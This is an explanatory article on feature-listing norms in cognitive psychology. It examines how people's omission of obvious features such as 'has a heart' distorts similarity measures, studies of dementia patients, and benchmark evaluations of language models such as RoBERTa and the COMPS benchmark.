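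If that is right, new instructions could add hearts to the lists even if the bias lies in memory, because they would change what comes to mind as well as what people think worth writing. To separate the two explanations, researchers could time people's answers about hearts under both sets of instructions. If participants had left out the heart because it seemed too obvious, new instructions should not make them quicker to confirm it, since they already had it in mind. If it had not occurred to them, instructions that make them think about living bodies should speed them up.

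## What do feature norms measure well, and what do they distort?

McRae and colleagues knew that participants in their 2005 norms favoured features that set a concept apart, and they considered this a strength. According to Kremer and Baroni, McRae's group reasoned that features shared by a great many things play only a small role when people identify objects or produce and understand language. If that is right, the norms lose little by leaving those features out.

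The argument works well for identifying objects, but it is weaker for language. Knowing that cows and horses have hearts doesn't help anyone tell them apart. But a reader of "the vet couldn't save the tiger" has to know that tigers can die, and "the pillow is hungry" sounds wrong only to someone who knows that pillows don't eat. People rarely think about such facts but rely on them to tell which sentences make sense.

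Work on similarity gives the defence some support. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) tests the idea behind Mirman and Magnuson's rating experiments, that rare shared features count for more. The paper compares people's similarity ratings for pairs such as zebra and lion with lists of features for the same things. In its simplest form, the principle gives each feature a weight of 1/C, where C is the number of things that have it. This is the same number as the feature's distinctiveness. A feature that two things have then counts 25 times as much as one that 50 things have, so leaving out "has a heart" should hardly matter. But the lists leave out many general features, and fifty of them with a weight of 1/50 each count as much together as two features with a weight of 1/2.

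### What listed features predict

If feature lists tell us something about people's concepts in general, they should predict what other people do in tasks that don't involve listing. Rosch and Mervis had used listed features to explain which members of a category people find typical. In 1997, McRae and colleagues asked whether listed features also predict quick responses.

Forty-eight students saw a word for a fifth of a second and, almost immediately after, a second word. They answered a question about the second word, such as "is it an object?" They took 760 milliseconds on average when the two words named similar things (lamp, then chandelier) and 807 when they didn't (goose, then chandelier). Psychologists call this speedup priming.

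The researchers then tested whether pairs with more similar feature lists produced more priming. They did for artifacts, where similarity between the lists explained 15 percent of the variation in response times that remained after accounting for how quickly students responded to each word when it followed an unrelated one. For living things, similarity explained 4 percent, which could easily be chance. A measure based on pairs of features that tend to occur together, such as fur and whiskers, explained 25 percent of the remaining variation for living things but almost none for artifacts.

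Forty other students rated the similarity of the same pairs at their own pace. The lists explained 33 percent of the variation in ratings for artifacts and 12 percent for living things. McRae and colleagues had expected features to predict the fast task better than the slow one, but for artifacts the opposite happened. This may be partly because response times are noisier than ratings.

The lists did worst for mammals, explaining 1 percent of the variation in ratings. Students had described cows as female, docile and milk-producing, and bulls as male, aggressive and horned, so cow and bull ranked only 79th of 88 pairs by the similarity of their lists, but 25th in the ratings. McRae and colleagues concluded that raters drew on knowledge from outside the lists, since everyone knows that cows and bulls are the same kind of animal. They are probably right, but the lists also leave out most of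 what cows and bulls have in common.

The 1997 study also included a verification test with 74 pairs of concepts and features. As Ashcraft had found, people confirmed often-listed features faster, but production frequency alone explained only 8 percent of the variation in response times. How well a feature fits with the others listed for the concept mattered more. For example, "hunted by people" tends to occur with 11 of the features that students listed for deer, but with only four of those they listed for duck. Students confirmed features that fit well in 820 milliseconds and features that fit less well in 912, even though the researchers had matched the two sets on production frequency. Together, fit, the familiarity of the concept and the feature's rank on the list explained 40 percent of the variation.

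Production frequency was also a weak predictor of how typical a feature is of its concept, explaining 9 percent of the variation in typicality ratings by 43 students.

In the priming experiment, students answered "is it animate?" and "does it grow?" in about three-quarters of a second and made few mistakes, though people rarely list these features for an animal. This result counts against the claim that general features matter little, and it fits the early brain responses to general information.

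Other sources of data predict priming at least as well as feature lists. *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* describes an experiment in which 31 people decided whether strings of letters were real words. Each of 210 nouns appeared twice, about a week apart, once after a word with a more similar meaning and once after a less similar one. The researchers measured similarity in several ways. One used the McRae feature norms, and another used ratings of how important 48 kinds of experience, such as colour, temperature and being within reach, are to a word's meaning. They also used WordNet, a database that sorts words into categories, and statistics on which words occur near each other in text.

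The McRae norms covered both the noun and the word shown before it for only 97 of the 210 nouns. For these, similarity according to the norms correlated at 0.46 with the amount of priming, and no other measure did reliably better or worse. But the norms no longer predicted priming reliably when the researchers held the 48 ratings constant, whereas the ratings still did when they held the norms constant. The norms also added nothing reliable to the predictions from WordNet or from two of the text-based measures. With only 97 nouns, the analysis could have missed a small contribution.

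Raters scored every word on all 48 dimensions, so their table has no empty cells, which may be part of its advantage. That can't be the whole explanation, because a table of 12 other rated dimensions, including musicality and familiarity, also had no gaps and predicted priming worse than nearly every other measure.

### A tiger, a trout and a pillow

McRae and colleagues measured the similarity of two lists by their cosine. If a₁ is the number of people who listed feature 1 for concept a, b₁ the number who listed it for concept b, and so on for the other features, then

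cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ [√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …)].

Identical lists have a cosine of 1, and lists with no feature in common have a cosine of 0. In the 1997 norms, sofa and couch score 0.88, pineapple and coconut 0.42, screwdriver and drill 0.21, and chair and whale 0. If a table records only whether people listed a feature, the cosine is the number of shared features divided by √(features of a × features of b).

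Suppose people list these features:

- **Tiger:** has stripes, has fur, has four legs, roars
- **Trout:** has fins, has scales, has gills, lives in rivers
- **Pillow:** is soft, is rectangular, contains feathers, found on beds

No feature appears on two lists, so every cosine is 0, and a tiger comes out as unrelated to a trout as to a pillow. If we add "is alive", "breathes" and "has a heart" wherever they are true, the tiger and the trout have seven features each and share three. Their cosine rises to 3/√(7 × 7), or 0.43, while the cosine between the tiger and the pillow stays at 0.

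| Pair | Listed features | Adding "is alive", "breathes", "has a heart" | Also adding "has weight", "takes up space" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger and trout | 0 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Tiger and pillow | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Trout and pillow | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

As the last column shows, the similarity of a tiger and a trout depends on how many shared features we include, so 0.43 isn't its true value. Murphy pointed out that we could go on adding shared features forever, and every cosine would approach 1. But every version with general features makes the trout more similar to the tiger than the pillow is, while the listed features alone don't.

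Real norms do somewhat better than this, because many people write that a tiger is an animal. If that statement stays in the table, the tiger and the trout share one feature out of five and score 0.2. Researchers who remove category statements also remove this shared feature.

Using raw production frequencies makes the problem worse. Suppose 15 people listed each of the four original features, and "is alive", "breathes" and "has a heart" just reached the cut-off with five mentions each. The cosine of tiger and trout is then 75/975, or 0.08, compared with 0.43 when the table records only yes or no. General features can reach the cut-off and still add little to the similarity score. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* avoids this with the Leuven data by turning every count above zero into a 1, so a feature counts in full if at least one of the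 four judges accepted it.

Leaving out general features distorts comparisons within a category much less. Suppose a tiger, a lion and a cow each have ten listed features, and the tiger shares six with the lion and three with the cow. The cosines are 0.6 and 0.3. If we add ten general features that all three animals have, the cosines become 0.8 and 0.65. The tiger still resembles the lion more than the cow, and as long as the lists are equally long, adding features that everything in the set has can never change the order. This fits a 2023 report by Suresh and colleagues that using a machine to fill in missing features helped explain similarity judgments for distantly related things.

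### Which features go together

Empty cells also affect which features seem to occur together. McRae and colleagues correlated the 240 features that occurred in at least three concepts, using all 190 concepts, and found 1,190 correlated pairs. Since nearly every cell is zero, a concept with neither feature is close to the average on both and adds hardly anything to the correlation, so the result depends largely on the concepts that have both. The researchers thought this was realistic, because the world contains so many possible features that a cat's lack of a handle can have little effect on what people learn.

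The argument about the cat and the handle assumes that the feature is really absent. The 1997 set has 38 birds and mammals, which all eat and have hearts, and nothing else in the set does either. In a complete table, "eats" and "has a heart" would therefore have a correlation of 1. But suppose each feature reaches the cut-off for only about one animal in six, as "eats" would if one person in ten mentioned it. Each would then be recorded for about seven animals, and the two groups would typically share one. The correlation would drop to about 0.1. The weakest of the 1,190 pairs has a correlation of about 0.25, so a perfect link between two features would be missing from the results.

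Gaps in the norms can also create false exceptions. McRae and colleagues gave negative scores to concepts that had only one feature of a correlated pair, such as the ostrich, which has feathers but doesn't fly. An animal would also get a negative score if people listed its fur but forgot its whiskers. Such mistakes can't have done much harm here, because the measure explained 25 percent of the variation in priming for living things with the negative scores and only 9 percent without them.

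The researchers also found that living things have more correlated pairs of features than artifacts do, about 33 per concept compared with 14. The missing features probably don't undermine this finding. Eating, breathing and having a heart occur together in many animals, so adding them should widen the gap, unless general features of artifacts, such as being made by people, added as many correlated pairs.

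### Patients who forget the stripes

Kremer and Baroni mention that researchers have used norms to study patients who lose knowledge of some categories but not others. The norms' omissions matter here because knowledge of general features often lasts longest.

In semantic dementia, people gradually lose their knowledge of words, objects and other people. According to the review *Frontotemporal dementias*, patients may still be able to name a cat, a dog and a horse but not a tiger or a zebra. They call the tiger a cat and the zebra a horse, or just say "animal".

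Feature norms can explain why a patient might call a tiger a cat. If the patient forgets the stripes and the roar, the remaining features, fur and four legs, also fit a cat. The norms don't explain as well why a patient might call a tiger an animal. If the patient forgets the fur and legs too, no features remain from the example above, and a model built on that list would predict that the patient knows nothing about tigers. But someone who calls a tiger an animal still knows a good deal about it, presumably including that it is alive and breathes.

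Tests that take their questions from norms can overstate a patient's loss for the same reason. Suppose a patient has forgotten all four distinctive features of an average concept in the McRae norms and two of its eight shared ones. The patient would score 50 percent on a test of the 12 listed features. If the test also had 12 general questions, such as whether a tiger breathes, and the patient got them all right, the score would be 75 percent. Neither score is the correct one, but a researcher who saw only the first would miss that the patient had kept the general knowledge.

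Naming mistakes alone don't prove that distinctive features are lost first. According to the review, naming also depends on how familiar a thing is, and most people see more cats than tigers. Studies that test the features directly, such as those in which patients choose a camel without a hump, are better evidence.

### Salient and necessary features

Philosophers who analyse a concept have usually looked for the features a thing must have to fall under it. In *Salient semantics*, the philosopher Kevin Reuter uses sharks to show how these features differ from the ones people list. A shark must be a fish. Every shark also has five to seven pairs of gills, but this isn't necessary, because sharks could evolve to have more. People readily list attacking humans, though it is neither necessary nor true of all sharks.

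By this standard, having a heart is probably universal among cows but not necessary, because a cow with a mechanical pump in place of its heart would still be a cow. Listing can't show this because people don't list hearts, and verification can't because judges say only whether cows have hearts, not whether they must.

Salient features can also mislead people about what belongs in a category. Reuter asked 40 people for three characteristic features of a conspiracy theory. Of the 39 who didn't give only examples, 34 included something negative, such as "far-fetched" or "lies". But the theory that Nixon took part in a conspiracy over Watergate is a conspiracy theory, and it is true. A definition based on the lists would exclude it. The lists are still the better guide to what people are likely to think when they hear a theory called a conspiracy theory.

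McRae and colleagues accept a similar limit, since they think slow reasoning also draws on knowledge other than features. One of their examples is the psychologist Frank Keil's question about a horse that has had surgery to look like a zebra but still gives birth to horses. Adults generally say it is a horse, even though it has the stripes people would list as a feature of zebras.

Feature listing suits the study of stereotypes because researchers want to know what comes to mind. Reuter describes an experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues in which people listed five typical features of a professor called either Mary or Jack. About three-quarters of each group wrote "smart" or something similar, but 39.5 percent called Mary hardworking, compared with 21.3 percent for Jack. This is modest evidence of a stereotype, because it was the only one of six comparisons to reach statistical significance.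 Still, the researchers didn't have to ask whether women professors work harder, a question that might have made participants careful.

### When a list is enough

Listed features are usually enough for:

- choosing more and less similar pairs within a category, such as birds or tools, for an experiment
- predicting how quickly people will confirm the features that others list
- finding out what a word brings to mind, including stereotypes
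- comparing what different groups, such as speakers of two languages, find worth mentioning

They are not enough for:

- measuring how similar things from different categories are, such as a tiger and a trout
- calculating how often general features occur together
- estimating how much a person knows, or how much a patient has lost
- showing that a concept lacks a feature
- deciding what a thing must have to belong to a category

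## What goes wrong when a language model is scored against feature norms?

Researchers who write software that learns facts about ordinary things from text need correct answers to check it against, and feature norms were an obvious source. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, credit Marco Baroni and Alessandro Lenci with the first such comparison, in 2008. In 2013, Devereux and colleagues called the McRae norms a gold standard and recommended norms as "ground truth", or correct answers, for programs that extract features from text.

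Devereux and colleagues worried mainly about wording. If a program reports that something "lives in sea" and the norms have "found in ocean", simply comparing the phrases finds no match. They therefore published the different phrases they had merged into each feature. This helps when people and the program state the same fact in different words, but not when the program reports a fact that nobody wrote down.

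Other researchers used norms to examine word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program computes from the contexts in which a word occurs, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. In property inference, a program predicts a word's features from its vector. Rosenfeld and Erk (2022), in *An analysis of property inference methods*, compare the main ways of doing this. The oldest, which Johns and Jones proposed in 2012, estimates a feature of a new word from the words it already has features for:

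value for the new word = sum over known words of (value for the known word × similarity^λ).

The value is the share of participants who listed the feature, the similarity is the cosine between the two vectors, and a larger λ gives less weight to distant words. Suppose "dog" has a similarity of 0.8 to "cat" and 0.2 to "truck", and λ is 1. If half the participants listed claws for "cat" and nobody did for "truck", the method gives "dog" 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for claws. If nobody listed a heart for either, it gives "dog" 0 for a heart. The norms for "dog" probably omit the heart too, so the method would be scored as correct for copying the omission from "cat".

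### Guessing the concept from its features

Weir and colleagues used the Cambridge norms in two tests of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that learn by filling in words missing from text. They tested a smaller and a larger version of each. All four are tiny by 2026 standards and their scores are out of date, but later researchers have had the same scoring problems.

In one test, a model had to name a concept from its features. The researchers added features one at a time, up to ten, starting with those the most people had listed. Given "A ___ has fur", the larger RoBERTa's top answers were dog, cat and fox. After eight features, including that the animal is big, has claws and lives in woods, its first answer was bear. The researchers could use only 266 of the 638 concepts, partly because the model had to answer with a single word from a list of about 21,000.

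They scored the answers by mean reciprocal rank. A model gets 1 point if the right word comes first in its ranking, 1/2 if second, 1/5 if fifth, and so on, and its score is the average over all concepts. With one feature, the larger RoBERTa scored 0.23. A model that always ranked the right word fourth would score 0.25, and one that always ranked it fifth would score 0.20. With ten features, the four models scored between about 0.5 and 0.85.

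A score above 0.5 doesn't mean that the right word came first for most concepts, although Weir and colleagues read it that way. A model that always ranked the right word second would score 0.5. But at 0.85, the right word must have come first at least 70 percent of the time, because a lower rank earns at most half a point.

Gaps in the norms do little harm in this test, because the listed features serve only as clues and the model isn't asked about features that people left out. An omitted feature such as "has a heart" would have been a poor clue anyway. But the clues sometimes fit more than one concept. For buffalo, the ten clues included horns, hair, four legs, eating grass and living in herds. RoBERTa's first answer was cow, and buffalo wasn't among its first five. This counted as a mistake, even though the clues fit a cow about as well.

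The test therefore shows that these models could connect a concept with the things people say about it. Features that many people had listed made better clues than features that few had listed. The test doesn't show whether the models would have agreed that a buffalo breathes.

### Asking for the features

In the other test, the models were given the concept and had to supply features, as people do in feature listing. The prompts had the form "Everyone knows that a bear has ___", with 495 to 583 concepts for each of five endings. Weir and colleagues counted an answer as correct if people had listed it for that concept, and dropped human answers of more than one word because the models could fill in only one word.

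They scored each ranking by average precision. To compute it, we go down the model's list and stop at every answer in the key. At each stop, we calculate the share of answers so far that are in the key. The average precision is the sum of these shares divided by the number of answers in the key, so a key answer that the model ranks very low adds almost nothing. The final score is the mean over all concepts.

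The researchers also checked whether the models ranked the correct answers in order of production frequency, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the results for the larger RoBERTa.

| Prompt ending | Average precision, all words | Average precision, only words people had used | Correlation with production frequency |
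|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| is a | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| has | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| has a | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| made of | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The scores are low compared with those for guessing concepts, and the correlations are weak. But Weir and colleagues warn that it may be unfair to expect a model to share people's preference for "goes moo" over "has a heart". The people in the Cambridge study knew they were describing a concept for researchers, whereas the model was only completing a sentence.

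The researchers added "Everyone knows that" to the prompts because they expected this problem. Without those words, the larger RoBERTa's score on the "has" prompts fell by nearly 0.3, almost to zero, while the models' average scores on the "is a" and "has a" prompts rose slightly. A score that depends this much on three words of the prompt is an unreliable measure of what a model knows about bears.

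### What a bear has

The table illustrates the scores with one concept, bear. It lists the five human answers that Weir and colleagues print, with the number of people out of 30 who gave each, and the larger RoBERTa's five most probable answers.

| People | RoBERTa (probability) | Is RoBERTa's answer among the people's five? | Is it true of bears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur (27) | teeth (0.36) | yes | yes |
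| claws (15) | claws (0.18) | yes | yes |
| teeth (11) | eyes (0.05) | no | yes |
| cubs (7) | ears (0.03) | no | yes |
| paws (7) | horns (0.02) | no | no |

RoBERTa gets two out of five when scored against the five answers people gave, and four out of five when scored by what is true of bears. Its only false answer is "horns", but scoring against the human list makes "eyes" just as wrong.

The model ranks teeth and claws first and second, so they contribute 2/5, or 0.4, to its average precision. The rest depends on where it ranks fur, cubs and paws. If we add eyes and ears to the answer key, the model's first four answers are all correct and contribute 4/7, or 0.57.

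Adding more true answers to the key while keeping the same measure would be a mistake, because each new entry makes every answer count for less. A bear also has a heart, a nose, lungs and bones. With 100 true answers in the key, the four good ones would together contribute only 0.04. If the key is meant to be complete, it makes more sense to count how many of the model's first five or ten answers are true.

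Restricting the model to words that people had used doesn't solve the problem either. Weir and colleagues reasoned that if people wrote a word for some concepts but not for others, it is probably untrue of the others. But if someone had written "has eyes" for an owl and no one had written it for a bear, "eyes" would be allowed and still count as wrong for the bear.

### Counting unlisted features as false

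This problem arose in *Feature2Vec*, which presents a program that places words and features in the same space and predicts the features nearest to a word. For a concept with K features in the norms, the evaluation counted how many of the program's top K predictions were among those features. On concepts it hadn't seen in training, the program matched 35 percent of the features in the McRae norms and 44 percent in the Cambridge norms.

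They then looked at some of the program's predictions themselves. The ten for kingfisher were that it has wings, a beak, feathers, a tail and legs, flies, swims, eats, lays eggs and is a bird. Only swimming is doubtful, since kingfishers dive for fish but don't really swim. The ten for avocado were worse, because one was that it is red. Since a prediction missing from the norms may still be true, the paper proposes that people check the program's most confident predictions, add the true ones to the norms and retrain the program.

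Checking is practical if people look only at the mismatches. The Cambridge test had 138 concepts with about 14 features each, or some 1,900 predictions, and roughly 1,100 of those didn't match, whereas the full table has 1.7 million cells. But correcting mismatches can only raise a score, so researchers who want to compare two programs have to check the mismatches of both.

Whoever scores the model also has to decide how to treat answers that are close to a listed one. When Weir and colleagues had models complete "a ladder is made of", RoBERTa's second answer was steel. For the feature norms, twenty-five people had written metal and nobody had written steel, so steel counted as wrong even though it is a metal.

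Even a good match with the norms can be hard to interpret. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) predicted the McRae features from BERT's word vectors and scored the top ten predictions by F1, which combines the share of predictions that are in the norms with the share of the norms' features that the predictions cover. BERT's vectors scored 0.25. When they used the McRae norms themselves as input, which contain the answers, the score was still only 0.27. When they gave each concept randomly chosen features, BERT's vectors scored 0.10.

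The ceiling is low mainly because 67 percent of the McRae features occur with only one concept. If that concept is in the test set, the program has no example to learn the feature from. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that such tests measure whether similar things have nearby vectors, not whether the vectors contain particular features. When they gave every concept in the McRae norms random categories, so that a raven might be classed as a fruit, the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23.

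### Grading by how many people wrote it

To correlate well with production frequency, a model must list true features and also put them in the order in which people find them worth mentioning. For the bear, people's order was fur, claws, teeth, while RoBERTa's was teeth, claws and, further down, fur. Although all three of RoBERTa's answers are right, the correlation on these three words is −1, the worst possible.

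Rosenfeld and Erk make the same point about property inference: the McRae norms list a tail for squirrels and zebras but not for tigers. They therefore scored every method twice, by its correlation with the values and by average precision, which measures only whether the features a concept has rank above the ones it doesn't. Average precision is the same whether 27 people or seven mentioned the fur.

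Average precision still depends on the zeros, so Rosenfeld and Erk added two data sets in which a zero means that the feature doesn't apply to the word. One came from the General Inquirer, which sorts words by sentiment and social meaning, and the other from the categories in WordNet. The people who compiled these resources put each word into every category that applied.

Label propagation, which passes features back and forth among words with similar vectors, had the best average precision on the feature norms. On the other data sets, a method that learns from negative cases as well as positive ones did best. Rosenfeld and Erk argue that such methods need examples of where a feature doesn't apply, which feature norms don't provide.

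They also replaced every zero with a negative number, to separate it more clearly from the low values of features that only a few people had listed. This improved average precision on the norms. But it also treats the tiger's unlisted tail as stronger evidence that tigers have no tail, and the norms used for scoring omit the tail too. Some of the improvement may therefore come from predicting better what people leave out.

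### Taking false examples from empty cells

To train or test a program on yes-or-no questions, researchers need false statements as well as true ones, but norms contain only features that people listed. The usual shortcut is to pair a concept with a feature the norms don't list for it and call the statement false.

Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, noticed that the Cambridge norms describe a falcon as a bird but not as an animal, so treating unlisted features as false would make "a falcon is an animal" false. They built a cleaner dataset for a handful of features. They inferred some answers from others, since every bird is an animal and hardly any food has wheels. For the rest, they asked online workers whether a feature applied ("yes", "mostly", "possibly" or "no") and left out the cases judged only "possibly".

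A small neural network that read word vectors scored an F1 of 0.59 for "is dangerous" with the original norms and 0.88 with the clean set. Much of the difference comes from the mix of examples rather than from errors in the norms. The clean set had 177 dangerous things and 104 harmless ones, so a program that labeled everything dangerous would have scored 0.77.

The clean set also made some questions too easy. The score for "is black" rose from 0.24 to 0.77, but Sommerauer and Fokkens suspect that the network had learned to recognise animals, because many of the black things were animals and many of the others weren't. A verified false example is better than a guessed one, but it tests little if the network can distinguish it from the true examples without knowing anything about colour.

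In *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) found that true features were often missing from the Cambridge norms. For example, people had listed "has a mouth" for only six of 152 animals. They write that earlier studies that treated unlisted features as false may therefore have "falsely rewarded or penalized" models.

A rough calculation shows how much missing features can lower a model's score. A follow-up paper reports that "can breathe" appears for only six of the 152 animals, though all of them breathe. The revised set has 521 concepts, so under the original labels 515 have an empty cell for "can breathe", and 146 of those are animals. If we pick false examples at random from the 515, about 28 percent of them will be things that do breathe. Suppose a model knows exactly what breathes and has to choose between a listed animal and a supposedly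 false example. It gets 72 percent of the pairs right, can only guess at the other 28 percent, and scores about 86 percent.

Misra and colleagues extended the norms by hand to 23,107 true pairs of concepts and features. They then made an equal number of false pairs by matching features with the most similar concepts that lack them, such as a zebra's stripes with a horse. This is a harder test than comparing a zebra with a table, but it works only because they had filled the gaps in the norms first. In the original norms, the concepts most similar to a dog that aren't listed with "can breathe" are nearly all other animals, so practically every "false" pair for that feature would be true.

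The researchers trained three language models to judge such statements. On this set, the models scored an F1 of 0.78 or 0.79, compared with about 0.67 for answering yes every time. The test features did not appear in the training set, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers from it.

### COMPS and the wug

The same three researchers turned the extended norms into a benchmark, *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022). Instead of having to produce a feature, the model is given two sentences, such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly", and the researchers check whether "can fly" is more probable after "A robin". Only the concept differs between the sentences, so the model's preference for "moos" over "has a heart" can't affect the result.

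The benchmark has 49,280 pairs covering 3,645 features. It pairs each concept that has a given feature with four concepts that lack it. The table lists the four paired with "zebra" for the feature of having stripes.

| How the researchers chose the false partner | Partner for zebra |
|---|---|
| closest in the WordNet categories | horse |
| most features in common | deer |
| word used in the most similar contexts | giraffe |
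| at random | bat |

The 22 models did well with random partners and much worse with similar ones. The best model, GPT-J, scored at most 76 percent on any of the three kinds of similar partner, while the weakest model scored 71 percent with random partners. GPT-J was correct against all four partners of a concept only 53 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for guessing.

Features that hold for all animals make up a small part of COMPS, even with the gaps filled. It uses at most ten concepts per feature, so "can breathe" accounts for no more than 40 of the 49,280 pairs. The false partners for "can breathe" must also be things that don't breathe, so no animal can serve as a harder partner. One example pairs a bear with a bottle. COMPS corrects the answers for "can breathe", but it still mostly tests distinctive features.

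The other half of COMPS tests inheritance, such as inferring that dogs breathe from the fact that animals do. The benchmark uses invented words so the model can't rely on sentences it has seen. It compares "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" with the same sentences with "penguin" in place of "robin".

The 22 models averaged 69 percent accuracy, slightly better than their 67 percent on the plain sentences about the same animals. In some cases a model was right about the wug and wrong about the robin, so it can't have been inferring the wug's features from the robin's. When the researchers put a sentence about another invented creature, such as "A dax is a penguin", between the wug's introduction and the question, average accuracy fell to 47 percent, about chance. GPT-J fell to 26 points below chance, because it tended to attribute the feature to whichever creature came last.

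*Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024) tested 12 newer models on the hardest version. Without examples, the models were again at chance on average. With up to six worked examples and some instructions, they did about as well as on the plain sentences. But when the task was changed to a question, "Which one of them has a flat tail?", several models chose the creature in the same position as in the examples. Models trained to follow instructions did better, though one still tended to choose whichever creature came first. A low score on this part of COMPS therefore doesn't show that a model lacks information about beavers, because the model may instead have trouble keeping track of two creatures.

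### When the gaps flatter a model

The errors described so far mostly lower a model's score unfairly, but they can also hide gaps in its knowledge. Suppose two models answer six questions, each about a different feature of cows, and the norms list only the first two features.

| Statement about cows | True? | In the norms? | Model A says | Model B says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moo | yes | yes | yes | yes |
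| give milk | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| have a heart | yes | no | yes | no |
| breathe | yes | no | yes | no |
| have wheels | no | no | no | no |
| have wings | no | no | no | no |
| **Score by truth** | | | **6** | **4** |
| **Score by the norms** | | | **4** | **6** |

Model B gets a perfect score by predicting that cows neither breathe nor have hearts. A program trained on the norms would tend to resemble Model B, and a language model might too, if people leave hearts out of ordinary writing as they do out of their lists.

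The results above don't suggest that the language models of 2020 and 2022 were much like B. RoBERTa answered "eyes" and "ears" for the bear, which are features that people tend to omit, and in COMPS the models were good at telling very different things apart. But researchers can see this only because they looked at individual answers or filled the gaps in the norms. A model like B would have looked better on a test that used the original norms as the answer key.

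Models can also get credit without knowing much about the concept. Weir and colleagues note that both versions of BERT predicted that nearly everything is made of wood. That prediction counts as correct for a ladder, because twenty people wrote that a ladder is made of wood, but the smaller BERT also made it for a sock.

### Scoring models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still evaluate models against feature norms, and they handle the missing features in different ways. Some use the McRae norms directly. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) uses them to compare a new model's word vectors with BERT's. It hides the features of 50 concepts at a time and predicts them by label propagation, following Rosenfeld and Erk. Label propagation is less affected by features missing from the training data, but the hidden features used to score the predictions come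 from the same incomplete lists.

Other researchers fill in missing features before they use the norms. Oneata and colleagues, for instance, had a language model do this for the McRae norms before they tested other models on them.

COMPS has become a standard way to avoid the problem. *Baby Scale* (2026) uses it to test models trained on the language that individual children hear, and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) uses it to test models that learn from small amounts of text. Both also use other benchmarks, so their results don't depend on norms alone.

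In *XCOMPS*, He, Nie and colleagues (2025) translated the COMPS concepts and features into 17 languages and tested Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. The model did well when the false example was a random concept, such as a wren paired with a toaster for "is used for heating food", and worse when it was a similar one. They take this as a sign that the model relies on conspicuous cues. That may be right, but the similar concepts for the toaster include a coffee maker and a kettle, and some people would say that a kettle heats food. People are more likely to disagree about whether an example is false when it resembles the true one, so some of the drop may come from disputable labels rather than the model.

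Production frequencies also remain in use as a measure of human opinion. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a study of how to detect stereotypes in language models, checks its method on the McRae norms. It takes two opposite features, such as "cool" and "warm", and computes how strongly people prefer one of them for a concept such as cucumber:

preference for "cool" = (number who listed "cool" + ε) ÷ (number who listed "cool" + number who listed "warm" + ε),

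where ε is a small number that keeps the fraction defined when nobody listed either. If ten people wrote "cool" and nobody wrote "warm", the preference is 1. It would also be 1 if only five had written "cool", and even if nobody had written either word, since the fraction is then ε/ε. If only "warm" appears, it is close to 0.

The paper reports that the human preferences cluster around 0 and 1, whereas the language models' preferences vary smoothly between them. Someone who has written that a cucumber is cool has no reason to add how warm it can get, so the cell for "warm" stays empty and the formula scores the omission as a certain preference for "cool". The clustering therefore doesn't show that people see things in black and white and models don't. Asking 30 people to choose between "cool" and "warm" for each concept would give graded human scores to compare with the model's.

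## Do language models list features the way people do?

Language models learn most of what they know about cows from text, and people leave obvious facts out of ordinary writing much as they leave them out of feature lists. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme gave the name "reporting bias" to the mismatch between how common something is and how often people write about it.

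KNEXT, a program that collects general statements about the world from books, newspapers, Wikipedia and blogs, extracted "a person may have eyes" almost a million times and "a person may have a spleen" fewer than 1,600 times. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" was nearly four times as common as "breathed". People also mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in 2006 the United States had 83 plane crashes and more than 100,000 motorcycle crashes.

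Gordon and Van Durme trace this partly to Grice's maxim of quantity and partly to a preference for interesting subjects. The second cause must matter a good deal, because practically everyone has both eyes and a spleen, so mentioning either tells a listener nothing new, yet people have more to say about eyes. The same may be true of the bear's teeth in the Cambridge norms.

Reporting bias makes obvious facts rare in text, but text can still imply them. Someone who writes "both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs, and "the tree had no branches" is worth writing only because trees usually have some. A sentence about a vet listening to a cow's heart implies that cows have hearts. The question is whether models learn facts that text mostly implies rather than states.

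### Green bananas

Colour offers an easy test, because people rarely mention the colour of a thing that has only one. In Google's collection of scanned books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) compared text with online workers' ratings of how often 521 objects come in each of 11 colours. Writers put a colour word before single-colour objects, such as carrots, in about 6 percent of mentions, and before objects that come in any colour, such as cars, in about 20 percent.

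Choosing the colour word that appears most often before an object's name gives the right colour for 44 percent of the 198 single-colour objects. The language models RoBERTa and GPT-2 did no better, at 43 and 40 percent.

Those results are out of date. A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same test to much larger models. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 82 percent of the single-colour objects right and Google's PaLM got 81. Of ten PaLM errors the researchers examined, they considered only one, a red picnic basket, a clear mistake. As PaLM grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters, its answers agreed more with people's judgments and slightly less with the word counts.

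Without the worked examples, PaLM scored only 53 percent. The examples can't have taught it the colours of 198 objects, so much of that knowledge was already in the model and the plain prompt didn't bring it out.

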